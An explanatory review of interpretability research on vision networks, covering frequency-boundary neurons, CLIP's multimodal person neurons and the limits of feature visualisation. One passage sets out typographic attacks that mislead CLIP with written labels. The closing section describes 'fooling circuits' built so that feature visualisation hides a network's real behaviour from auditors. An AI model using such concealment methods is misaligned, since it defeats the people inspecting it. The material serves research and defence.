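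3a:70 seems to use neuron 181 in conv2d2 mainly as another source of evidence for fine texture. Neuron 181 responds to texture contrast and already has a spatial structure, so it seemed to be an exception that could pass an oriented signal straight to mixed3a. In that case, its weights to 3a:70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window, but they resemble those of the high-frequency neurons.

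The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which the label "high frequency" doesn't cover. This response may explain why the high-frequency side of the optimised images contains only those colours.

InceptionV1's design may have made the two factors unusually clear. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network compresses the earlier neurons' signals into a few channels, much as NMF does, before combining them across positions. Schubert and colleagues point out this problem, which makes the results from other networks more important.

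### Use in the next layer

The researchers ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. High-low frequency detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, lines, curves, textures and other features. The researchers call boundary detection by far the main use of high-low frequency detectors, but the count of eight is hard to interpret without knowing how common boundary detectors are across the layer.

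The individual connections are easier to interpret. Neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries and receives strong excitation from high-low frequency detectors with a vertical dividing line, whichever side has the fine texture. An object may be more or less textured than its background, so it makes sense for a boundary detector to respond to both arrangements. The neuron combines this signal with evidence from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Negative weights allow an object detector to respond less when a boundary interrupts a region that should be continuous.

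All of this evidence comes from weights, since the team reports no ablation of the fifteen neurons.

### Matches in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They measured depth as a layer's index divided by the number of layers. The matching layers are at about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% in InceptionV4, and mixed3a in InceptionV1 is also at about 33%. Each match is a single neuron rather than a combination of neurons chosen to imitate the original. Each network has a family of these neurons that covers the full circle of orientations.

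Neurons with similar optimised images might still work differently, so the team repeated the factorisation in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3. Each factorisation produced one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. This is stronger evidence for universality than similar images alone. It also answers much of the concern about InceptionV1's compression step, because the factors appear in networks without one. However, these networks all learned to classify photographs. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also had some candidate detectors, but the researchers report only three directions for it.

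Entezari and Bair had already found such neurons in AlexNet, in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019). They started from a report that some neurons in area V4 of the macaque's visual cortex prefer blurred shapes. They presented 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur to AlexNet and looked for neurons that responded most at an intermediate level. In the second convolutional layer, seven of the 256 neurons met their strict criterion. One of these, number 41, responded to a blurred or blank region at the lower left next to a textured region at the upper right. The image patches that suppressed it most had the opposite arrangement.

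Entezari and Bair realised that their shapes could miss some neurons of this type, because blurring a whole shape could increase the response from one half of the window and decrease it from the other. They then examined the strongest positive and negative patches for all 256 neurons and judged that 36 responded primarily, and another 16 secondarily, to a boundary between blur and sharp detail. These counts are subjective, but they had found the same kind of feature by a different method. They also predicted that neurons of this type would be found in the visual cortex of animals.

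### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in the first cortical area that processes vision. They used a method called an inception loop. On the first day, researchers record how an animal's neurons respond to images. Overnight, they train an artificial network to predict those responses and use it to design new images. They then show the animal the new images and record from the same neurons, which can reveal mistakes in the network's predictions.

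The team showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while a microscope recorded light from a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The model was a small convolutional network with a separate output for each neuron and corrections for eye movements, pupil size and running. They tested it on 100 photographs kept out of training, each shown to the mice ten times. They divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest value that noise in the recordings would allow. The median result was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

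For each neuron they studied, they first optimised a single image to produce the strongest predicted response. This is feature visualisation applied to a model of a real neuron. To find out which changes the neuron tolerates, they then adapted a method that Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) had developed for artificial networks. Starting from 20 noisy copies of the optimal image, they minimised

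L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · minᵢⱼ d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the optimal image, d is the distance between two images in pixel values, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r*. The second term favours a larger distance between the two most similar images. The result is a set of 20 images that all drive the neuron strongly but differ as much as possible.

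The images for many neurons had the same two-part structure. In one part of the neuron's receptive field, the pattern was nearly identical in all 20 images. In the other part, the texture could shift from image to image, as if each image showed a different piece of one larger texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of an optimised texture in the other. For comparison, they made images with shifting texture across the whole receptive field, and control images that were closer in pixel values to the optimal image than any of the 20 varied images were. The table gives the average responses in living mice.

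| Images shown | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75% | Optimal image |
| Controls: optimal image altered in random directions | 55% | Varied images |
| Controls: natural image patches | 63% | Varied images |
| Shifting texture in the whole receptive field | 31% | Varied images |
| Shifting texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% | Varied images |

Responses to the varied images were somewhat below the 85% that the model had predicted, a statistically significant difference in this sample of 500 neurons from eight mice. The control images differed less from the optimal image but produced weaker responses, which shows that the neurons tolerate certain changes rather than small changes in general. The gap between 31% and 86% is the best evidence for a division into two parts. Both parts also contribute to the response, since masking the fixed part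 of the optimal image reduced the response to 74% and masking the variable part reduced it to 33%.

In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers chose neurons that tolerated relatively large changes, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is in a typical neuron. They report that a check on randomly selected neurons supported the same conclusions.

The neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors in the textures they prefer. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the variable part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part, while about 5% showed the opposite preference. To test whether this helps detect boundaries, the team took outlines from photographs of birds and filled the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99.1% of the neurons, the image with the strongest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed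 in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

Three of the four image types in this test contained boundaries, so random choice would have given about 75%. The 99.1% is more convincing when compared with the results for simulated versions of the classic edge-detecting cells, most of which preferred a single uniform pattern. Experiments in living mice confirmed the two-part structure, but the boundary tests took place only in the model, so the preference for frequency boundaries remains a prediction.

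### How far the resemblance goes

Ding and colleagues compare the mouse neurons to high-low frequency detectors and suggest that artificial and biological systems may share this way of detecting boundaries. Entezari and Bair made their prediction before anyone had described the mouse neurons, which makes the match more persuasive. The mouse results support the idea that a change in spatial frequency is a useful cue for separating objects from backgrounds, and they make it less likely that the detectors are peculiar to networks trained on labelled photographs.

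The mouse model is itself a convolutional network, so the resemblance might come from the model and not the mouse. Responses in living animals are strong evidence that the two-part structure comes from the mouse, but the evidence for the frequency preference is less direct. When the team trained the same kind of model on simulated edge-detecting cells and applied the same procedure, it found almost no difference in frequency between the two parts. If the method alone created the preference, the difference should have appeared there too.

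The two kinds of neuron also differ. In the mouse, the parts are defined by how much change they tolerate, and the low-frequency part requires a particular pattern. The low-frequency factor in InceptionV1 responds to coarse texture in general, and Schubert and colleagues did not test whether one side of a detector tolerates more change than the other. Showing both systems the same images would reveal how similar their responses are.

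The resemblance also does not show that the brain computes the feature in the same way. In InceptionV1, researchers can trace the detectors back through the weights to two general texture signals. For the mouse, Ding and colleagues used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with a map of the connections between its neurons. They studied 19 neurons and the 706 connections they made to others in the same layers. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more change than the neurons that supplied them, which is consistent with tolerance building up in stages. This result does not establish whether separate high- and low-frequency signals feed the two parts of a receptive field, as they do in the artificial network.

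## Person neurons in CLIP

High-low frequency detectors belong to an early stage of vision. Researchers have also compared neurons near the end of CLIP, an artificial neural network, with cells in the human brain, because both seem to respond to particular people. OpenAI announced CLIP in 2021 and trained it on images from the internet and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the photograph.

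Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, claimed that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to one person or character across photographs, drawings and written names. They called these neurons multimodal. The written names are part of the image, so the text encoder plays no role. Earlier image classifiers had no comparable neurons. For example, neuron 483 in InceptionV1 responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

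Most of the examples come from the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. In a sample of 50 neurons from this layer, the team judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. They used optimised images, the dataset examples with the strongest activations, and the English words that activated each neuron most when rendered as images. All three methods show what activates a neuron strongly, so the 76% may include neurons whose weaker activations have a different meaning.

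### The human neurons

Researchers compare CLIP's person neurons to the "Halle Berry" neuron and similar cells, which Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 after recording from electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, the best known of these cells responded to seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and landmarks. Eighty pictures are a limited test of specificity, because a neuron that responded to one unrelated picture in a hundred would have a 45% chance of responding to none of them. By contrast, researchers can test a CLIP neuron on millions of images.

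Human neurons that respond to a written name are also less common than the famous examples suggest. In the recordings for *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them (27%) also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

Feucht, writing with Bau, finds the analogy with the brain a little odd. CLIP has to extract high-level meaning from images to match them to captions, so abstract features are to be expected, but she was surprised that some of them are represented by single neurons. Goh and colleagues also describe the abstraction as a natural result of aligning images with text. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) provides some broader evidence for a resemblance, finding that networks trained on more than one kind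 of input explained brain scans of the human hippocampus better than networks trained on one. But brain scans cannot resolve individual neurons, so this does not test the claim about single cells.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". It also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from the films and comics. Neither "Spider-Man" nor "spider" alone explains all these responses, and the neuron seems to respond to a topic that includes both. Goh and colleagues prefer to describe such neurons this way. They avoid "grandmother neuron", a term for a hypothetical cell that responds to only one person, because CLIP's neurons also respond to associated things.

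A single optimised image tends to blend so many kinds of input or show only one of them, so the team steered the optimisation towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the theme from the activations of an earlier layer, and then searched for an image x that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of earlier activations, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore favours signs of the theme that also affect the neuron. A face appears in the resulting image partly because the researchers chose that theme, but its details still give information about the neuron. For example, the faces for CLIP's emotion neurons have matching expressions,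 such as smiling or crying.

The published evidence for the Spider-Man neuron consists of optimised images and dataset examples. The team did not report what share of its activations involve Spider-Man, so its specificity is unknown. They tested the Donald Trump neuron more thoroughly.

### The Trump neuron at different activation levels

Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. To study the neuron's full range of activations, they used the method from the study of curve detectors. A labeller who could not see the activations sorted about 650 images into categories. The images came from every activation level, including those where the input to the ReLU was negative.

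The team measured the neuron's activation in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Related images can include caricatures and effigies of him, as well as political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats, all of which activate the neuron strongly. For lower activations, the team published a chart of the categories but gave no percentages in the text. People who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate the neuron more weakly.

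The most negative values came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team checked this result by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights" and taking the top ten images for each phrase without looking at the activations. Most of these images scored between about −3 and −6. Negative values show what inhibits the neuron, but the ReLU sets them all to zero, so later layers receive the same value for −3 and −6.

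As with the curve detectors, this method measures specificity but not sensitivity, so the team also chose a set of people and tested how the neuron responded to each. They searched for photographs of Trump and ten other public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed those without a clear view of the face, and compared the activations. Using the same search phrase for everyone makes it less likely that microphones or stages explain the differences. The neuron's response roughly followed how closely people associate each figure with Trump. Writing in the photographs is a possible confounder, because the neuron also responds to text and a photograph of Pence at a rally may include a sign with Trump's name. The team does not mention removing such signs.

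### Is "Trump neuron" the right name?

The name "Trump neuron" is accurate for the strongest activations. But pictures of Pence also activate the neuron, and most of the images that activate it may not show Trump, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones. A filter for pictures of Trump could work well with a threshold of 30 standard deviations, but a much lower threshold would also select pictures of his associates.

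CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and represents them with a combination of neurons. The combination for Pence includes the Trump neuron, so that neuron's response to Pence is not necessarily a mistake. A weak activation can help to identify Pence, and it would be wrong to read it as weak evidence that Trump is present.

A broader name such as "Trump administration" would also mislead, because the neuron responds much more strongly to Trump than to his colleagues. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares person neurons to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. "Content associated with Trump, most strongly Trump himself" is clumsier but fits more of the evidence. The same problem arises with human neurons. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston neuron also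 responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites an Oprah Winfrey neuron that responded more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

The strongest examples would have been a worse guide to another CLIP neuron, which seems to represent East Africa. The team labelled more than 400 images for this neuron. Its strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national associations, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. An engineer who had seen only the top images might use the neuron to detect references to the region and end up sorting photographs by ethnicity.

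### Objects with the wrong label

If the same neurons respond to an object and to the word for it, labelling one object with the word for another should push CLIP towards the wrong class. The team tested this by putting misleading labels on household items, which often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack.

To measure how often the attack works, the researchers overlaid text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations then classified each image. An attack succeeded if the target class ranked first with the text but not without it. Without the text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images.

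| Added text | Target class | Success rate | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Covering part of a photograph would rarely be enough to move it into one particular class out of 1,000. The team selected texts that seemed likely to work, so these success rates do not apply to an average word.

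The attacks found by inspecting neurons are the most relevant to the interpretation. The team tried dollar signs, which do not name a class, because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The attack worked, which shows that the inputs a neuron responds to can be used to predict a mistake that would otherwise be hard to guess. But the added text can affect every neuron, and the experiment does not show how much of the error is due to this one.

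The team also compared CLIP with people doing the Stroop task, in which the name of one colour appears in another colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when naming the displayed colour, and CLIP had a very high error rate. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) later used the task to look for neurons that respond to both colours and their names, and found some in earlier layers than the person neurons.

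### Removing and redirecting neurons

Goh and colleagues intervened directly on some emotion neurons by raising a neuron's activation on a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word increased. This shows that single neurons can influence the output, but most emotion words depended on several. "Jealous", for example, combined a neuron for success with one for grumpiness. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that changing the activations of multimodal neurons in a captioning model could remove concepts from the captions.

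Ablating one neuron in CLIP reveals little, because other neurons make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, tried to get around this problem in versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. These encoders cut an image into patches and collect information from the patches through units called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight and adds a transformed, weighted sum to a summary position, which becomes the encoder's output. The part of a neuron's effect that passes from one patch through one later head is

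p · a · PWv

where p is the neuron's activation on the patch, a is the head's weight for the patch, and v is the direction along which the neuron writes. The matrices W and P carry that direction through the head and into the space that images share with captions. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum over all patches and later heads. It leaves out the ways in which other components would react to a change in the neuron.

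Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations instead, so that later components could compensate, accuracy was 52.3%. A neuron's second-order effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, but these images often showed unrelated things. For example, one neuron contributed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

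They used such overlaps to predict mistakes, much as Goh and colleagues had done with written words. For each pair of classes, they found words that the relevant neurons linked to the wrong class, and used other AI models to generate pictures that included the things those words named. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as "deer", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the other four pairs, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. These rates are low, but they support the descriptions of the neurons, because the pictures contained no object from the wrong class.

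Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the kind of CLIP model that contains the Trump neuron. In these models, the last convolutional layer feeds a single layer of attention heads, so the same neuron can contribute differently to the output through each head. When they approximated each neuron's contribution by one direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using one direction for each neuron-head pair did not lower accuracy. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Neuron-head pairs are therefore better units of analysis than neurons, although many are still polysemantic.

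On this evidence, CLIP usually represents a concept with a set of components, even when one neuron responds to it far more strongly than the rest. Some concepts seem to have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's researchers reported that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. None of these studies ablated the Trump neuron, but CLIP could probably still recognise him without it because of the overlap between neurons.

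CLIP's response to written text also depends on sets of attention heads. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, added text to photographs and ranked the heads in five transformer versions of CLIP by how much of their attention went to the text. They removed heads in that order, keeping a removal only if it reduced errors from misleading text and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Removing them raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points on ImageNet photographs with misleading text added. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect of misleading text by changing how much attention these heads gave to the image patches, which is good evidence that the heads pass on information about the written word.

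Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found similar heads by applying a method related to sparse autoencoders to each head separately. Some heads mainly contained features for objects, and others features for text. Suppressing the text heads raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of mislabelled objects, and lowered it from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) instead suppressed a set of SAE features in the last layer, which raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on a benchmark of typographic attacks.

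These interventions remove much of the response to writing while largely preserving object recognition, so the two are at least partly separate inside the transformer versions of CLIP. The result may not hold for the ResNet version, which has no attention heads before the layer with the person neurons. Hufe and colleagues caution that even in the transformers, their method protects only the summary position. The written word remains in the image patches, which many larger systems built on CLIP also use.

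## How far optimised images and top examples can be trusted

The images that activated CLIP's East Africa neuron most strongly poorly represented its weaker, more common activations. Top examples can also mislead because they depend on which dataset a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in BERT, a Google language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

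### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had searched only one collection would have had good reason to give the neuron a name that was wrong for the others.

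To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, those with the highest activations along a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
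|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets rarely had one. But they appeared along random directions as often as in neurons, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found in image networks. Neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The explanation is partly geometric. Each collection covers a narrow range of English, and a simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The collections therefore occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one collection to another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction represents nothing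 they share.

Unusual sentences added to the problem. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of the top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the team removed these outliers. Annotators may also have imagined some patterns, as the number they reported ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

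Ten sentences from the novels are about 0.005% of that collection, so they reveal little about the rest of the activation range. To examine the whole range, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. By chance, a count would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most of the trends in one collection did not carry over to the others.

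Sampling examples from a feature's whole activation range would show when a label fits only the top ten sentences. It would miss a label that fits text from Quora but not from novels, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Even with both precautions, annotators may see patterns that aren't there, and a label that fits four datasets may not fit a fifth.

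### How researchers make optimised images

Feature visualisation avoids the choice of a collection, because the search can reach images that nobody has photographed. But researchers have to restrict the search to get images that people can read. In a convolutional network, the target of the search is often a neuron's average activation over all positions. For a set of n images, the objective has the general form

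maximise Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + μ D(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here a is the activation, R is a regulariser that penalises images resembling noise, and D is the diversity term, which grows as the images become less alike. The researcher chooses λ and μ, the weights of R and D.

Without regularisation, the search tends to end in fine, noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, describe several remedies. One is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working. Another is to weaken the high-frequency part of each change. A third is to penalise total variation, the difference between neighbouring pixels:

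R(x) = (1/HW) Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|)

where H and W are the image's height and width. In a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, a checkerboard of single pixels has a total variation of almost 2. An image with one black half and one white half has a total variation of 0.01.

These choices affect how the image looks, and a natural-looking image may still show things the network doesn't need. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out that the settings had been tuned mainly for InceptionV1. To compare several networks, they adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term separately for each neuron, so that the images would activate the neurons to a similar degree.

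### What people can predict from the images

If an optimised image explains a neuron, it should help people predict how the neuron responds to a photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants had to tell which of two new photographs had a very high activation and which had a very low one. They were given nine reference images that activated the neuron strongly and nine that activated it least. The references were either optimised images or photographs.

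Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Neurons that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, so the published examples probably didn't make the images seem more readable than they are.

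Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs, because participants can match general appearance without working out what the neuron detects. The team replied that the purpose of an interpretation is to explain responses to natural images. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to predict activations, but it does not show whether participants could have said what the neuron responds to. The test was also easy by design, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the activation range.

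Optimised images are meant mainly to separate the causes of a neuron's activation from things that merely appear alongside them, such as dog fur from dog heads, rather than to predict activations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this supposed advantage by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron, each with a square patch over a different place. In one copy, the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

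| Reference images or strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Always leave the main object uncovered | 63% |
| Always cover the area with less variation | 63% |

Optimised images helped participants, but no more than photographs, mixtures of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They raised scores by only about seven percentage points over having no reference images. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. But the patches had a fixed size and shape, so some may have covered several possible causes at once. The experiment is strong evidence that optimised images don't generally give people a large advantage in understanding what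 causes a neuron to activate, but a trained researcher could still use them to settle a particular question about one neuron.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and similar units. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in every network. With photographs, participants scored about 80%, and newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimised images were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial changes than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still far more helpful. Scores fell sharply when the two test photographs produced less extreme activations, so even photographs mostly help explain the ends of a unit's activation range.

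### Solving the task by elimination

Participants might pick the right photograph without understanding the neuron. If the least activating references all show corn and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, the other is probably correct. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking (25,000th of 50,000). These should reveal almost nothing about what activates the neuron, so people should have scored 50%.

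They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance. Zimmermann and colleagues had given ResNet-50 the higher score, 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when the scores are compared with these new baselines. ResNet-50 gained 23 points over its baseline, and the transformer gained 27.

The control makes comparisons between networks unreliable, but the main result holds because most of the gain over guessing remains. Elimination also cannot fully explain why people did better with photographs than with optimised images. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and people scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image. The task with covered patches also had no weakly activating references.

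Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without multiple-choice answers, so participants could not succeed by ruling out a wrong option, and applied them to SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

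To score a click, let p be the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and let m be the share with a value below the photograph's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If m is 0.6, a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.875 and one with p = 0.3 scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance. The term is slightly loose, because random clicking would average 0.75 − 0.5m. If a feature is active in one small area, most pixels fall below the average, so m might be 0.8 and the average score for random clicking would be 0.35.

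The team used one AI model to measure how well the written descriptions matched the photographs, and another to measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the click scores as percentages.

| Network | How it learned | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Human labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
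| ViT-S (smaller) | Human labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four networks trained without human labels scored below ViT-B, a network of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at predicting where its features were active and agreed least about what those features were. People's confidence in an interpretation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

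Networks whose features were active in smaller areas scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between locality and the click score. The scoring rule does not explain this, since it slightly disadvantages such features. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on visual tasks, but six networks are too few to establish that, and several of the correlations they call non-significant are large, such as −0.77 between the quality of the descriptions and performance at dividing an image into objects. The heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active, although a second way of producing them gave broadly the same ranking.

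### Networks built to deceive

An optimised image may have little to do with a neuron's normal behaviour, even when people understand the image correctly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which the optimised images were unrelated to how the neurons normally behaved.

One of their methods uses what they call a fooling circuit. It starts with two existing neurons, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to doughnuts (D). The researchers trained a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualisation. They then added neurons that, in simplified form, compute

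B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Because E is 1, B is zero, C is 8 and A is 8. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The optimised image for A therefore shows a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as one.

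The classifier classified 99.49% of test images correctly. The team could use it to shuffle the optimised images for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, or to make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier and relies instead on the fact that optimised images usually activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do. The team modified a layer of ResNet-50 by adding units that stay at zero on natural images and take over when the activation exceeds the natural range. All 512 neurons in the layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and accuracy on photographs did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor who relied on feature visualisation.

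Training is unlikely to produce a fooling circuit by accident. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an ordinary network, InceptionV1, by comparing how it processes photographs and optimised images. They used images optimised for neurons in the last layer, because each of these neurons corresponds to a known class. In every earlier layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for a class's optimised image and those for photographs of that class. They scaled this similarity so that 1 was the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 the value for photographs of different classes.

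The similarity was close to zero for roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the optimised image for a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

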